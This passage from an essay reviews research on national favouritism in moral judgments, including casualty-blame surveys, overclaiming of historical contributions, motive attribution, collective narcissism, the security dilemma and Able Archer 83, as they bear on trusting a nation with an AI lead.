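The most detailed of these experiments, reported in *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts* (Toshkov and Mazepus, 2026), concerns a real war. In July 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,200 people in Poland, where 91 per cent of the public supported paying for military equipment for Ukraine. Each respondent read one of six short scenarios in which a rocket killed civilians. The attackers were Russian and the defenders Ukrainian, or the reverse.

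The study also used three versions of events. In the first, the defenders did nothing to bring about the deaths. In the second, they moved into a building where civilians were sheltering, and the attackers then hit it. In the third, civilians moved into a building that the defenders already occupied, and the defenders failed to leave. Respondents rated how much they agreed that each side was responsible, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages across all three versions.

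| Role in the scenario | Russian soldiers | Ukrainian soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 6.15 | 4.74 |
| Defenders | 4.71 | 2.75 |

Respondents held the attackers far more responsible than the defenders when Russians fired on Ukrainians (6.15 against 2.75), but divided responsibility almost equally when Ukrainians fired on Russians (4.74 against 4.71). Their judgments of the attackers hardly depended on which of the three stories they read.

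The oddest result came from the simplest version, in which the defenders had no part in the deaths. Respondents still gave Russian defenders an average rating of about 4.65, above the midpoint of the scale, while Ukrainian defenders in the same position received about 2.3. Respondents may have been blaming the Russians for starting the real war, in which case they were answering a broader question than the one they were asked.

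At the end of 2024, Toshkov and Mazepus ran a second Polish experiment that left out the nationalities. This time, the details of the story mostly mattered in the ways they had predicted. Respondents assigned less of the cause to the anonymous attackers than others had assigned to Russian attackers, but more than others had assigned to Ukrainian ones. Hostility to Russia and favour to Ukraine had therefore both contributed, although the two surveys were more than two years apart and opinion could have shifted in between.

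Like the French-Canadian students, the Poles were judging a friendly country that was not their own. Toshkov and Mazepus expect that Russians and Ukrainians would have shown an even larger effect, but they didn't test this. They did show that people in a third country can be strongly partisan when they live next to the war and support one of the armies. An impartialist looking for outside judges of a contest between two powers would need to know how much each judge has at stake.

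### Experiments that found no double standard

Some researchers have looked for double standards and failed to find them. *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* in effect tests whether a perpetrator's alliance with the United States matters to Americans. It reports two surveys, one of 1,000 people in late 2022 and one of 4,002 in September 2023. Respondents considered a hypothetical democracy that was six months from having a nuclear bomb, and said whether the United States should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers varied whether the country imprisoned or tortured citizens for their beliefs and, separately, whether it had a military alliance with the United States.

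In the larger survey, human rights violations raised support for an attack by 10.6 percentage points on average. Violations by an ally did not raise it any less, which is evidence against a double standard among Americans. Support for attacking a violator was 46.9 per cent when the country was not an ally and half a point lower when it was. The smaller survey had the same result, although some earlier experiments had found people less willing to impose sanctions on violators that were strategic partners.

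This is good evidence that people don't automatically excuse their country's allies. But the surveys asked only about foreign countries, and respondents knew the ally only from a few lines of description, whereas the Poles had spent months following a war between two countries they knew. A formal alliance may be too weak a tie to change anyone's moral judgment. The surveys also asked whether to start a war, and someone could condemn an ally's abuses less than a non-ally's yet hold the same view on whether to bomb either country.

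Reimer, Branković and colleagues, in *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (2025), tested group loyalty within a country. In three preregistered experiments, they asked 2,776 participants whether controversial protest actions, such as blocking a road, were acceptable, and varied who was protesting and for what. They found no consistent bias toward protesters of the participant's own class, race or gender. Progressive participants did find more actions acceptable when they shared the protesters' cause. Conservatives showed a smaller effect of this kind on abortion and none on defunding the police.

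These experiments don't concern nations, which, unlike classes or genders, have governments, armies and rivals. But they are evidence against the idea that group-serving bias occurs in every group and setting. As in Sagan and Valentino's survey, the cause affected the judgments of people who had no particular loyalty to the actors. Neither null result comes from an experiment in which people judged their own country's acts, so neither contradicts the findings on torture and unlawful killing.

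### Past conduct as a reason to judge differently

The experiments that compared a wide range of acts by two great powers concerned the Cold War and relied on students, who may differ from older citizens and from officials. The later studies of the general public cover a much narrower set of acts, nearly all violent, and people may not judge a decision to share or withhold a technology in the same way.

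A broader sample wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that a country's record can be a good reason to read the same act differently. Suppose an observer thinks country A is 80 per cent likely to be mainly defensive and country B 30 per cent likely. Both move troops to a border. If defensive and aggressive states are equally likely to do this, the move shouldn't change either estimate, and the observer can conclude that A is probably defensive and B probably isn't without favouring either country.

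Now suppose that both countries let in foreign newspapers, and that defensive states do this nine times as often as aggressive ones. By Bayes' rule, the observer should be about 97 per cent confident that A is defensive and 79 per cent confident that B is. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 18. A fair-minded observer could therefore produce roughly the pattern that Oskamp and Hartry found, with a wide gap for warlike acts and a narrow one for the free spread of information. Toshkov and Mazepus likewise say that their respondents were not necessarily irrational, since the Poles already knew who had invaded whom.

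This defence depends on where the 80 per cent came from. An observer who reads A's troop movement as defensive because A is trustworthy, and then treats that reading as further evidence that A is trustworthy, has counted the same trust twice. After ten such movements, the observer would be nearly certain of A's good intentions without having learned anything about them. Much of a citizen's confidence in the home country's record may come from this double counting, and an experiment with a single act can't measure how much.

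Asking citizens of both rival countries to judge the same pairs of acts would help. If Americans and Soviets had each judged their own side's warlike acts as defensive and the other side's as aggressive, reputation could not have justified both sets of answers, because they would have relied on incompatible accounts of the same history. Oskamp and his successors questioned only North American students. The six-country study of harm by insiders and outsiders, which included China and the United States, comes closer to this design, but it examined harm between people rather than state policy.

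## Why people overrate their own country's goodwill

Before citizens can judge how their country treats foreigners, they have to hear what it did, remember it and decide why it did it. Their attachment to the nation and their confidence in their own fairness can then affect the judgment. Each of these five stages can bias it in the country's favour. No study has followed a single judgment through all five, and several of the best studies measured only something close to national benevolence, so any explanation has to combine separate findings.

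### What citizens hear

Few people see their government deal with foreigners, so most depend on journalists, teachers and politicians for nearly everything they know about it. In *Understanding the war in Ukraine*, Beattie and Sherstoboeva (2025) tested how well these sources had served Russians and Americans by surveying more than 1,000 people in each country in the months after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

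They first identified the account of the war that politicians and the main media outlets repeated most in each country. In the Russian account, Russia was conducting a limited operation to protect ethnic Russians from a Ukrainian government that was controlled by neo-Nazis and served the United States. In the American account, Putin started an illegal war because he wanted to rebuild an empire and feared democracy next door, and his complaints about NATO were an excuse.

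For each account, the researchers put together five true statements and five false ones. On the Russian side, one true statement was the UN's estimate of deaths in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and one false statement was that American-funded laboratories were developing weapons against people with Slavic genes. On the American side, one true statement was that the UN Secretary-General had condemned the invasion as illegal, and one false statement was that Putin had called in a 1999 newspaper article for a new Russian Empire.

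On an ordinary quiz, someone who believes everything their own side says can score as well as someone who knows a fair amount. The researchers avoided this problem with signal detection, which compares how often people accept true statements with how often they accept false ones. A wide difference between the two rates shows knowledge. If both rates are high, people are ready to believe whatever fits their side's account.

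| Source of the statements | Respondents | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian account | Russians | 81% | 73% |
| Russian account | Americans | 62% | 46% |
| American account | Americans | 65% | 65% |
| American account | Russians | 63% | 48% |

Both groups judged about 11 of the 20 statements correctly, when guessing would have produced 10. Americans accepted true and false statements from the American account equally often, so as a group they couldn't tell which were true. Russians did slightly better with the Russian account but accepted almost three-quarters of its false statements. Both groups were better at telling true from false in the other country's account than in their own. Russians favored their own side's account much more than Americans did and were more confident in their answers.

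Neither public showed a general tendency to reject the other side's statements. The American statements were also mostly about Russia's motives and conduct, with little about American kindness. An American who believed them all would think too poorly of Russia, but not necessarily too well of the United States. That alone could change which country they judge more benevolent, and a goodwill premise depends on that comparison.

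The results don't imply that the two accounts were equally accurate. Both researchers condemn the invasion as a crime of aggression and acknowledge that their views may have influenced which statements they chose. Some Russians may also have given the answers that seemed safest, because their government was punishing dissent.

It's also unclear how much of the bias came from the media and how much from the audience. The Russian government had closed the remaining independent outlets, so people had little besides state media to go on. American journalists were free to report what they liked, but earlier research suggests that their coverage of foreign affairs tends to stay within the range of opinion among American politicians. In a 2022 poll in five countries, only a third of Americans saw a wide range of perspectives on the war in their media, the lowest share of the five. People may also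 have believed flattering statements because they wanted to. Beattie and Sherstoboeva think both causes contributed, but a survey of beliefs can't separate them.

### What they remember

People who hear a balanced report may still remember it selectively. In Zaromb, Liu and colleagues' *We Made History*, students in 35 countries estimated what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. The national averages of the 6,185 students added up to 1,156 per cent, according to Singal's *“National narcissism” is rife, finds survey of 35 countries* (2018). Russians claimed 61 per cent, Britons 55 per cent, Americans 30 per cent and the Swiss, who claimed the least, 11 per cent.

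The students came from one university per country, so these aren't national averages. Nobody can calculate the correct share for any one country, but the total shows that most of the estimates must be far too high.

Students with more pride in their country and loyalty to it tended to claim more for it, but this explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. Zaromb and colleagues suggest that many students relied on how easily examples came to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Norwegian students learn Norwegian history, so they can think of many Norwegian contributions and comparatively few from, say, Ethiopia.

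Experiments with an invented country support this explanation. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes how Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues asked 302 people how much a territory called Adivigan had contributed to the history of a country called Oloram. Some read that Oloram had 5 territories, others that it had 20, and others 50. With nothing else to go on, sensible guesses would be 20, 5 and 2 per cent. The average answers were 23, 16 and 12 per cent. The participants had no loyalty to Adivigan but overrated its contribution because it was the territory they were thinking about.

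If a country's schools and monuments commemorate its generous acts more than its cruel ones, people who searched their memories for evidence of how their country treats foreigners would find the generous acts first. The same shortcut that leads a student to claim half of world history for Russia should therefore affect judgments of goodwill too, even though the student isn't necessarily claiming that Russia has been kind.

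In *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) asked 1,338 people from eleven countries how much their own country had contributed to the war effort. Respondents from the eight Allied countries in the study claimed a total of 309 per cent of the victory for their own countries, although many other countries had fought on the same side. Russians claimed 75 per cent, Americans 54 per cent and Britons 51 per cent. In most of the countries, people scored about 90 per cent on a basic test about the war, so ignorance of the main facts doesn't explain the claims.

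Germans, Japanese and Italians together claimed 140 per cent of the Axis war effort. Few people would want extra credit for that war, so this result again suggests that some of the overclaiming comes from knowing one's own history best. However, the researchers asked about "effort", and people might have claimed less if asked who was responsible for the defeat.

Outsiders gave each Allied country much less credit than its own citizens did, but their answers weren't obviously more accurate. On average, people in other countries credited the United States with 27 per cent of the victory and the Soviet Union with 20 per cent. Yet about 1.1 million Soviet soldiers died at Stalingrad alone, compared with some 417,000 Americans in the whole war. Deaths are a crude measure of contribution, and the United States also supplied its allies on a vast scale. Still, Roediger and colleagues suspect that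 American films and novels have led people elsewhere to underrate the Soviet part. So people in third countries can share a mistaken memory of who did what, especially when one power produces much of the world's entertainment.

Memories of wrongdoing bear more directly on benevolence. *Heroes, victims* (2025), from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reports a survey of 5,474 people in Austria, Belgium, France, Hungary, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Ukraine. Fiona Kazarovytska and her colleagues asked how much people agreed with statements about their own population under Nazi rule, such as "Most of the people in my country actively fought against the Nazis". In all eight countries, people tended to see their population as both victims and heroes.

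Historical records show that governments or parts of the population in many countries actively cooperated with the Nazis. Some officials helped organise deportations, some governments passed antisemitic laws, and some people took part in the violence. This voluntary collaboration featured far less in what people remembered. Many of the victims were fellow citizens or neighbours, so the survey is about a nation's moral record in general rather than its treatment of foreigners.

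Respondents to the survey also widely believed that people in their country had collaborated out of fear or under coercion. This was true of some collaborators, since the occupiers did kill people who defied them. But someone who accepts fear or coercion as the general explanation can remember the collaboration and still think well of the nation.

### How they explain an act

Social psychologists distinguish between explaining an act by the actor's character and explaining it by the circumstances. In *The Ultimate Attribution Error* (1979), Thomas Pettigrew argued that prejudice affects which explanation people choose. A prejudiced observer attributes the bad acts of another group's members to their character, but explains away their good acts as luck, an exception, unusual effort or the pressure of the situation. People tend to be more generous about their own group, treating its good acts,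 but not its bad ones, as evidence of character.

Someone who reasons this way can accept every fact about their own country and a rival and still judge the two unequally. If both countries donate vaccines and ban vaccine exports, that person might see their own country's donation as generosity and its ban as an emergency measure, but see the rival's donation as propaganda and its ban as proof of what it really thinks of foreigners.

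In *Value-Guided Attributions* (1989), Sande, Goethals and colleagues found that American students attributed better motives to an act when the United States was responsible for it than when the Soviet Union was. This helps explain the double standard that Oskamp and Hartry found two decades earlier. People who think that one side builds missiles out of fear and the other out of ambition will approve of only the first side's programme.

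In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many people on each side supported violence across the Gaza-Israel border. Respondents rated how strongly each side was motivated by love for its own people and by hatred of the other side. Higher numbers in the table mean a stronger motive.

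| Who was judging | Whose motives | Love for own group | Hatred of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each population thought its own side was motivated more by love than by hatred, and the other side more by hatred than by love. Palestinians saw love as only slightly stronger than hatred among their own motives. Waytz and colleagues suggest that a less powerful group may find it more acceptable to express anger at those with power over it.

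The two populations disagreed about each group's motives, so at least one population was wrong about each group. It's harder to tell which, because nobody has measured either side's true motives. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, and don't claim to have shown that any particular answer is wrong.

Love for one's own group is different from goodwill toward foreigners. In the formula H + wF, a state that fights only out of love for its own people may have a w of zero, while one that fights out of hatred has a negative w. A citizen who attributes love to the home country and hatred to its rival can therefore conclude that foreigners would be better off under the home country's leadership, without crediting it with any kindness toward them. So even someone quite cynical about their own government can accept the goodwill premise's comparison.

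Believing that the other side acts out of hatred may also make a conflict harder to end. In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate, less inclined to vote for a peace deal and more likely to think that Palestinians could never change. These correlations were modest, and despair about peace may also have led people to see hatred.

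The motive asymmetry also appears between American political parties. Waytz and colleagues found it among 285 Democrats and Republicans, and Hughes and Stewart found it in two further samples, one of which they questioned again after three months. Liane Young, one of the researchers behind the original study, thinks the asymmetry is partly due to what people see. According to Boston College, she and her colleagues argue that people often watch members of their own group care for one another but see their rivals mainly in heated conflict.

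### Attachment to the nation

Psychologists have found that how keenly people defend their country may depend more on the kind of attachment they feel than on its strength. One kind, collective narcissism, is a belief in the greatness of one's group combined with resentment that others don't recognise it. Researchers measure national collective narcissism by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "My nation deserves special treatment" and "I will never be satisfied until my nation gets the recognition it deserves", both quoted in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. People can feel proud of their country and close to their compatriots without agreeing with either statement.

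*Moral Tribalism* (Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke, 2020) tested whether this resentful attachment makes people excuse the mistreatment of foreigners. Participants read an invented news story about a pub owner who threw out foreign customers after another customer provoked an argument with them. The foreigners went to the police, but a prosecutor dropped the case against the owner. One version was set in England with Polish customers, and the other in Poland with English customers. Participants then rated how moral the prosecutor's decision was, from 1 to 5.

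Among the 404 British participants in the larger of two such experiments, the prosecutor's nationality made no difference to the average rating, because two opposite reactions offset each other. People one standard deviation above the average for collective narcissism rated the British prosecutor about 0.3 points higher than the Polish one. People one standard deviation below the average rated the British prosecutor about 0.4 points lower. The first experiment, with 185 Polish and British participants, found the same pattern.

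Someone one standard deviation above the British average for collective narcissism scored about 3.3 on the six-point scale, just below the midpoint, so the high scorers weren't extreme nationalists. It seems a fairly ordinary level of resentment can go with favouritism.

People with low scores weren't neutral either. Bocian and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to distance themselves from a compatriot who had behaved questionably. If so, some citizens may judge their own country too harshly, and taking pride in being unpatriotic doesn't guarantee accuracy.

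People's collective narcissism mattered more than how strongly they identified with their nation. In the larger experiment, strong identification was associated with favouritism when the researchers considered it alone, but not when they controlled for collective narcissism, which often accompanies it. Affection for one's country may therefore do little to distort judgment unless it comes with a sense of grievance.

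Another experiment is especially relevant to people who claim to be impartial. In 2018, President Trump decided to remain a partner of Saudi Arabia despite accusations that its crown prince had been involved in the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. About five months after Reuters reported the decision, 711 Americans each read one of two versions of its article. In one, Trump said he wouldn't destroy "the economy for our country". In the other, the researchers had changed his words so that he was protecting "the world economy".

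An impartialist should think the second reason is at least as good as the first. People high in collective narcissism judged the decision about 0.3 points more moral on a seven-point scale when it served the American economy. The reason made no significant difference to the judgments of people low in collective narcissism. The effect was small, and people high in collective narcissism approved of the decision much more than people low in it, whichever reason was given.

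Bocian and colleagues also asked 382 Democrats and Republicans whether the Senate had acted morally in confirming Brett Kavanaugh, a Republican nominee accused of sexual assault, to the Supreme Court. Even among people low in collective narcissism about their party, Republicans rated the decision about 2.7 points higher than Democrats did on a seven-point scale. Among people high in it, the difference was about 4.4 points.

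The researchers think open conflict may bring out bias in people who would otherwise judge fairly. This would help reconcile their results with those of Tarrant and colleagues, whose British and American participants were more forgiving on average when their own security services had tortured a suspect. A struggle between great powers may be more like the Senate fight than a pub dispute, which doesn't threaten anyone's country, so the even-handed average in the pub experiments shouldn't reassure anyone much.

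National narcissism also differs between countries. In data on 50,757 people in 56 countries, Aleksandra Cichocka, Nikhil Sengupta and their colleagues found less of it in countries more closely integrated into global trade, culture, technology and governance. They report in the SPSP article that this held after they took into account national wealth, inequality, military strength and involvement in conflicts. Isolation may make citizens feel that others undervalue their nation, though nations with resentful citizens may also choose to isolate themselves.

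### Why the bias is hard to notice

Looking inward is an unreliable way to check for bias, because people see bias more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. This tendency is called the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people think they are less susceptible to a range of biases than others are.

In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler argued that people see themselves as less biased than others because they use different evidence for each judgment. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts and intentions, but they give more weight to behavior when judging someone else. Most of the processes that bias a judgment are unconscious, so even people who examine their own minds honestly usually find no bias.

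Pronin and Kugler tested whether people rely on behaviour when judging others simply because they can't see into other minds. They gave observers access to the thoughts of the person whose bias they were judging, and the blind spot persisted. Participants also said that they should rely on introspection to assess their own bias but that their peers should not.

These experiments were about individuals, but the same habit could easily distort judgments of nations. Citizens know from their own feelings that they wish foreigners well, and they may assume that their compatriots and government feel the same. They cannot feel what a rival country's citizens feel, so they judge that country by its behaviour. They then compare their own country's presumed good intentions with the rival's conduct.

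Hughes and Stewart note that the blind spot extends to group conflict, where people may notice bias in the other group's judgments without recognising a preference in their own. An impartialist who supports a national AI lead may sincerely report feeling no national favouritism. That report is some evidence of what the person values, but very little evidence of whether they have estimated the government's goodwill correctly, because selective news and memory don't feel like favouritism.

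### One record, seen from home

An invented case shows how the five causes can combine. Suppose that over ten years the government of Norland faces ten choices between its own citizens and foreigners. In five of them it accepts real losses at home to help foreigners, and in the other five it protects its citizens in ways that harm foreigners, for example by banning exports of a medicine during an epidemic. A fair summary would be that it put foreigners first half the time.

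Marta, a citizen of Norland, reads the national newspapers, which report all five generous acts and three of the harmful ones. A few years later she remembers four of the generous acts, because anniversaries and speeches have reminded her of them, and two of the harmful ones. One of the harmful acts she remembers is the export ban, but she also remembers that hospitals were running short. She decides that ministers had no choice and doesn't count the ban against them, so her tally is four generous acts and one harmful one.

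Marta then reads in a foreign newspaper about a harmful act by Norland that she had never heard of. She already believes that other countries resent Norland's success, so she dismisses the article as more resentment. She asks herself whether she is being fair, and concludes that she is because she remembers thinking carefully about each act and feels no ill will toward anyone abroad. She estimates that Norland puts foreigners first 80 per cent of the time.

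Marta hasn't lied to herself or made a gross error at any point. Even if she had been low in collective narcissism and had counted the newly reported act, her tally would have been four to two, or 67 per cent, and she would still have overrated her government. A citizen with the same habits in a rival country with an identical record would reach the same flattering figure for his own government. If his newspapers covered Norland's harmful acts in full and ignored its generous ones, he and Marta would disagree completely about which country foreigners should prefer.

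### What better information could correct

Now suppose Marta receives a list of all ten acts and believes it. If she still excuses about half of the harmful ones, she will count five generous acts against two or three harmful ones, and her estimate will fall from 80 per cent to between 63 and 71 per cent. Full information removes a good part of her error, and the rest comes from the excuses she makes for harmful acts.

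People revise factual beliefs when they receive the facts, as Huang's Chinese respondents did after learning what foreigners thought of China. But which facts they receive seems to matter. In Beattie and Sherstoboeva's survey, Russians who were better at telling truth from falsehood in the Russian account were less supportive of escalating the war, while those who were better at doing so in the American account were more supportive. Beattie and Sherstoboeva suggest that Russian state media may present weak versions of foreign criticism to refute them, so that viewers become familiar with the criticism and resistant to it. The correlations can't confirm this explanation, but they do suggest that knowing what the other side says doesn't adequately replace knowing which of your own side's claims are false.

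Information about other countries is the most useful kind for correcting errors of memory. Ross and colleagues found that extra facts about Adivigan, a territory of Oloram, made people overestimate its role in the country's history even more. People who learned only that it was one of twenty territories credited it with 14 per cent of that history, while those who read detailed facts about its banks and trees credited it with 36 per cent. In another experiment, where Oloram had five territories, people who rated Adivigan alone gave it 39 per cent, but people who rated all five gave it the correct 20 per cent.

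The same remedy worked less well with real nations. When Roediger and colleagues listed eight Allied countries and an "other" category and required the shares to total 100 per cent, Americans' claim for their own country fell from 54 to 37 per cent, Britons' from 51 to 29, and Russians' only from 75 to 64. The eight countries' claims for themselves still totalled 191 per cent. Someone comparing two powers' goodwill could likewise list what each has done for and to foreigners before rating either, which would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

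Learning more about what a state did often won't settle why it did it, but people can sometimes judge motives more fairly without new facts. Waytz and colleagues promised some of their 331 Democratic and Republican participants money for judging the other party accurately. Participants without this incentive rated hatred above love as the other party's motive, at 5.27 to 3.89. Those offered money rated love higher, at 4.70 to 4.35. They were also somewhat more optimistic about resolving the conflict, which suggests that they weren't just guessing which answer would earn the money.

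This is encouraging because it means people can judge a rival's motives more fairly when they have a reason to try. But the experiment concerned parties within one country, whose members often know people on the other side. Nobody pays citizens to judge a foreign rival accurately, and politicians and commentators may lose support if they seem too understanding of one.

Information is least likely to help people whose attachment to the nation depends on its reputation. Bocian and colleagues cite earlier research in Poland, where people high in collective narcissism reacted aggressively to accusations of Polish antisemitism during and after the Second World War. Ordinary national identification had no such effect. A person who already thinks the world undervalues their country takes a damaging fact from abroad as another insult. They might accept the same fact more readily from a compatriot,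 though none of these experiments tested that.

Learning facts about foreign policy won't remove the bias blind spot, since people can know all of them and still trust their introspection. Pronin and Kugler did reduce it in individuals by teaching them how much of human judgment happens outside awareness, and therefore how little introspection can detect. Those participants stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers. But becoming more modest about their own objectivity doesn't by itself make people's estimates of a government's goodwill more accurate.

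## Whether officials share the bias

Most citizens would have no say in how their nation used a lead in AI. Ministers, generals, intelligence officers and company executives would decide, and they know far more about foreign affairs than the students and survey respondents in most studies of national bias. If expertise removes the bias, someone arguing for a national lead could rely on officials' judgment instead of the public's.

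Several founders of the modern study of international relations thought leaders were as prone to national self-righteousness as anyone. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr argued that dominant powers mistake arrangements that suit them for arrangements that benefit everyone. Nineteenth-century Britain recommended free trade to all nations when British industries stood to gain most from it. Countries satisfied with their position likewise praise peace because it lets them keep what they have. Carr thought such principles were usually unconscious reflections of national policy, so the people who preached them could be sincere.

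The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr explained in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) how unselfish people come to serve selfish states. Patriotism asks individuals to make sacrifices for their country, which then uses their devotion for its own ends. On this view, a diplomat or soldier knows that their sacrifice was unselfish and may therefore find it hard to believe that the cause was selfish. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), thought that nearly all nations are tempted to present their aims as the moral purposes of the universe. He feared that governments that did so would turn disputes over interests into crusades.

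All three relied on history and their own experience, and none measured anything. At most, they showed that powerful states have a motive to believe flattering things about themselves, which doesn't make those things false. Free trade, for example, may well have benefited many countries besides Britain.

The English historian Herbert Butterfield made a narrower claim in *History and Human Relations* (1951), that leaders feel their own fear of a rival vividly but can't feel the rival's fear of them. They know they mean no harm, and they assume the rival knows this too. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gathered examples in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In one, John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State in the 1950s, said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev needed no convincing of American good intentions because he already knew that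 the United States was not an aggressor.

This mistake is different from overrating one's own goodwill. Dulles may have been right that the United States had no plans to attack and still wrong to think Khrushchev knew it. But the two errors reinforce each other, since leaders who think their good intentions are obvious to everyone have little reason to re-examine them.

### How defence comes to look like attack

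The security dilemma is the situation in which steps a state takes to defend itself look threatening to others, who respond in kind. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), which gives new weapons, military alerts and new alliances as examples of such steps. A typical sequence between two states, A and B, runs as follows:

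1. A cannot be sure what B will do in future, so it buys missiles as a precaution.
2. B can see A's missiles but not A's motives, and the missiles could be used in an attack.
3. B buys missiles of its own.
4. A knows that its own purchase was defensive, so it takes B's purchase as a sign of hostility.
5. A buys more missiles, and both states end up poorer and less safe than before.

Two unbiased governments could take the early steps out of uncertainty alone. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If A had built bunkers, B would have had less to worry about. AI may be hard to classify as defensive or offensive, since a system that finds weaknesses in software could protect a country's own networks or break into a rival's.

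Misjudged self-image matters at the fourth step, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is greedy, meaning it wants to expand, and a 70 per cent chance that B wants only security. A greedy state would have a 90 per cent chance of buying missiles. A state that wants only security would have an 80 per cent chance of buying them if it feared A, but only a 10 per cent chance if it knew A was harmless.

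If A's leaders understand that B may well fear them, B's purchase of missiles raises their estimate of the probability that B is greedy only slightly, from 30 to about 33 per cent. If they are certain that B knows they are harmless, the same purchase raises it to 79 per cent. The leaders reason correctly in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what they think B believes about them.

### Able Archer and Reagan's surprise

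In the autumn of 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very poor. President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March and announced a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to station new American missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared that these could hit their command posts within minutes. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) cites Reagan's policies as measures that one side considered defensive and the other aggressive.

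Soviet intelligence services had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, in an operation called RYaN. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, that year's edition of an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, an invasion from the east escalated until NATO launched nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise also included new message formats and periods of radio silence, which an anxious observer could have mistaken for preparations for a real attack.

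US intelligence reports released decades later describe Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland going on higher alert, with some preparing nuclear weapons for use. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert. Raising it would have continued the escalation. But Perroots didn't know how frightened the Soviet side might be, and a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that his decision had been fortunate but poorly informed.

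A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), he described learning that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of the United States. "Perhaps this shouldn't have surprised me, but it did," he wrote. He had always felt that it must be clear to anyone from American deeds that Americans were a moral people who had always used their power only for good.

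Reagan's assumption contained two beliefs. The first was that the United States wasn't planning a nuclear attack, which a president is in an excellent position to know. The second was that his country had always used its power for good. Soviet leaders could have disputed that by pointing to the American troops sent to Russia during its civil war, or to the 1953 coup in Iran that the CIA helped organise. A goodwill premise resembles this second belief, and Reagan's office gave him no special insight into whether it was true.

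Historians disagree about how dangerous the Able Archer exercise was. In May 1984, a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that some of their alarm was for political effect. The advisory board's 1990 report criticised that conclusion and warned that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since used Warsaw Pact records to argue that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for the start of an attack. If he is right, they understood NATO's immediate intentions better than the popular story suggests.

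That would weaken Able Archer as an example of a near-disaster, but it wouldn't explain away Reagan's surprise, which he attributed to several years of dealing with Soviet leaders. A sceptic could still doubt the memoir, because a retired president had reason to present his change of policy toward the Soviet Union as something he had learned. But admitting a blind spot isn't an obvious way to flatter oneself, and the diary suggests he was thinking along these lines at the time. The case shows that a president could hold this belief sincerely, but not how many other leaders do.

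### How Americans and Chinese judge each other's motives

Oskamp and his successors never asked Soviet students the same questions. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek studied both sides of a newer rivalry in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), running parallel experiments in China and the United States.

In *Perceiving a Competitor* (US Army War College, 2026), the psychologist Allison Abbe describes how, in 2016, American and Chinese respondents considered two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. Both groups attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

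As with the Israelis and Palestinians, the two publics can't both be right about either country. If both countries were defensive, each public misjudged its rival. If both were offensive, each misjudged itself. If only one was offensive, its own citizens were wrong about both. Real motives are mixed, so the truth probably doesn't fit any of these cases exactly.

The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's point of view first. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but Chinese respondents saw the American step as a sign of weakness and became more inclined to escalate. Kertzer and his colleagues concluded that taking a rival's perspective can backfire when people feel the rival threatens their identity or goals. In later surveys, Mark Bell and Kai Quek (2025) had little success in weakening such perceptions by other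 means.

The difference between the two peoples may be temporary. Abbe points out that Americans have become more hostile to China since 2016, and that the share who call it an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, so Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did.

People may also try to imagine a rival's fears and get them wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 people in the United States. Half rated nine ways climate change or illegal immigration might harm them. The others guessed the ratings of people worried about the issue.

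Participants who themselves thought the issue was dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who didn't were less likely than someone answering at random to give a plausible set of ratings, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones. They had evidently tried, but misunderstood the people who were worried. Thinking about those people's emotions first didn't help.

An official who sees nothing dangerous in their own country's power has much the same difficulty understanding why a rival fears it. Understanding that fear should be even harder between governments, which have reasons to deceive each other.

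### When power makes others look more dangerous

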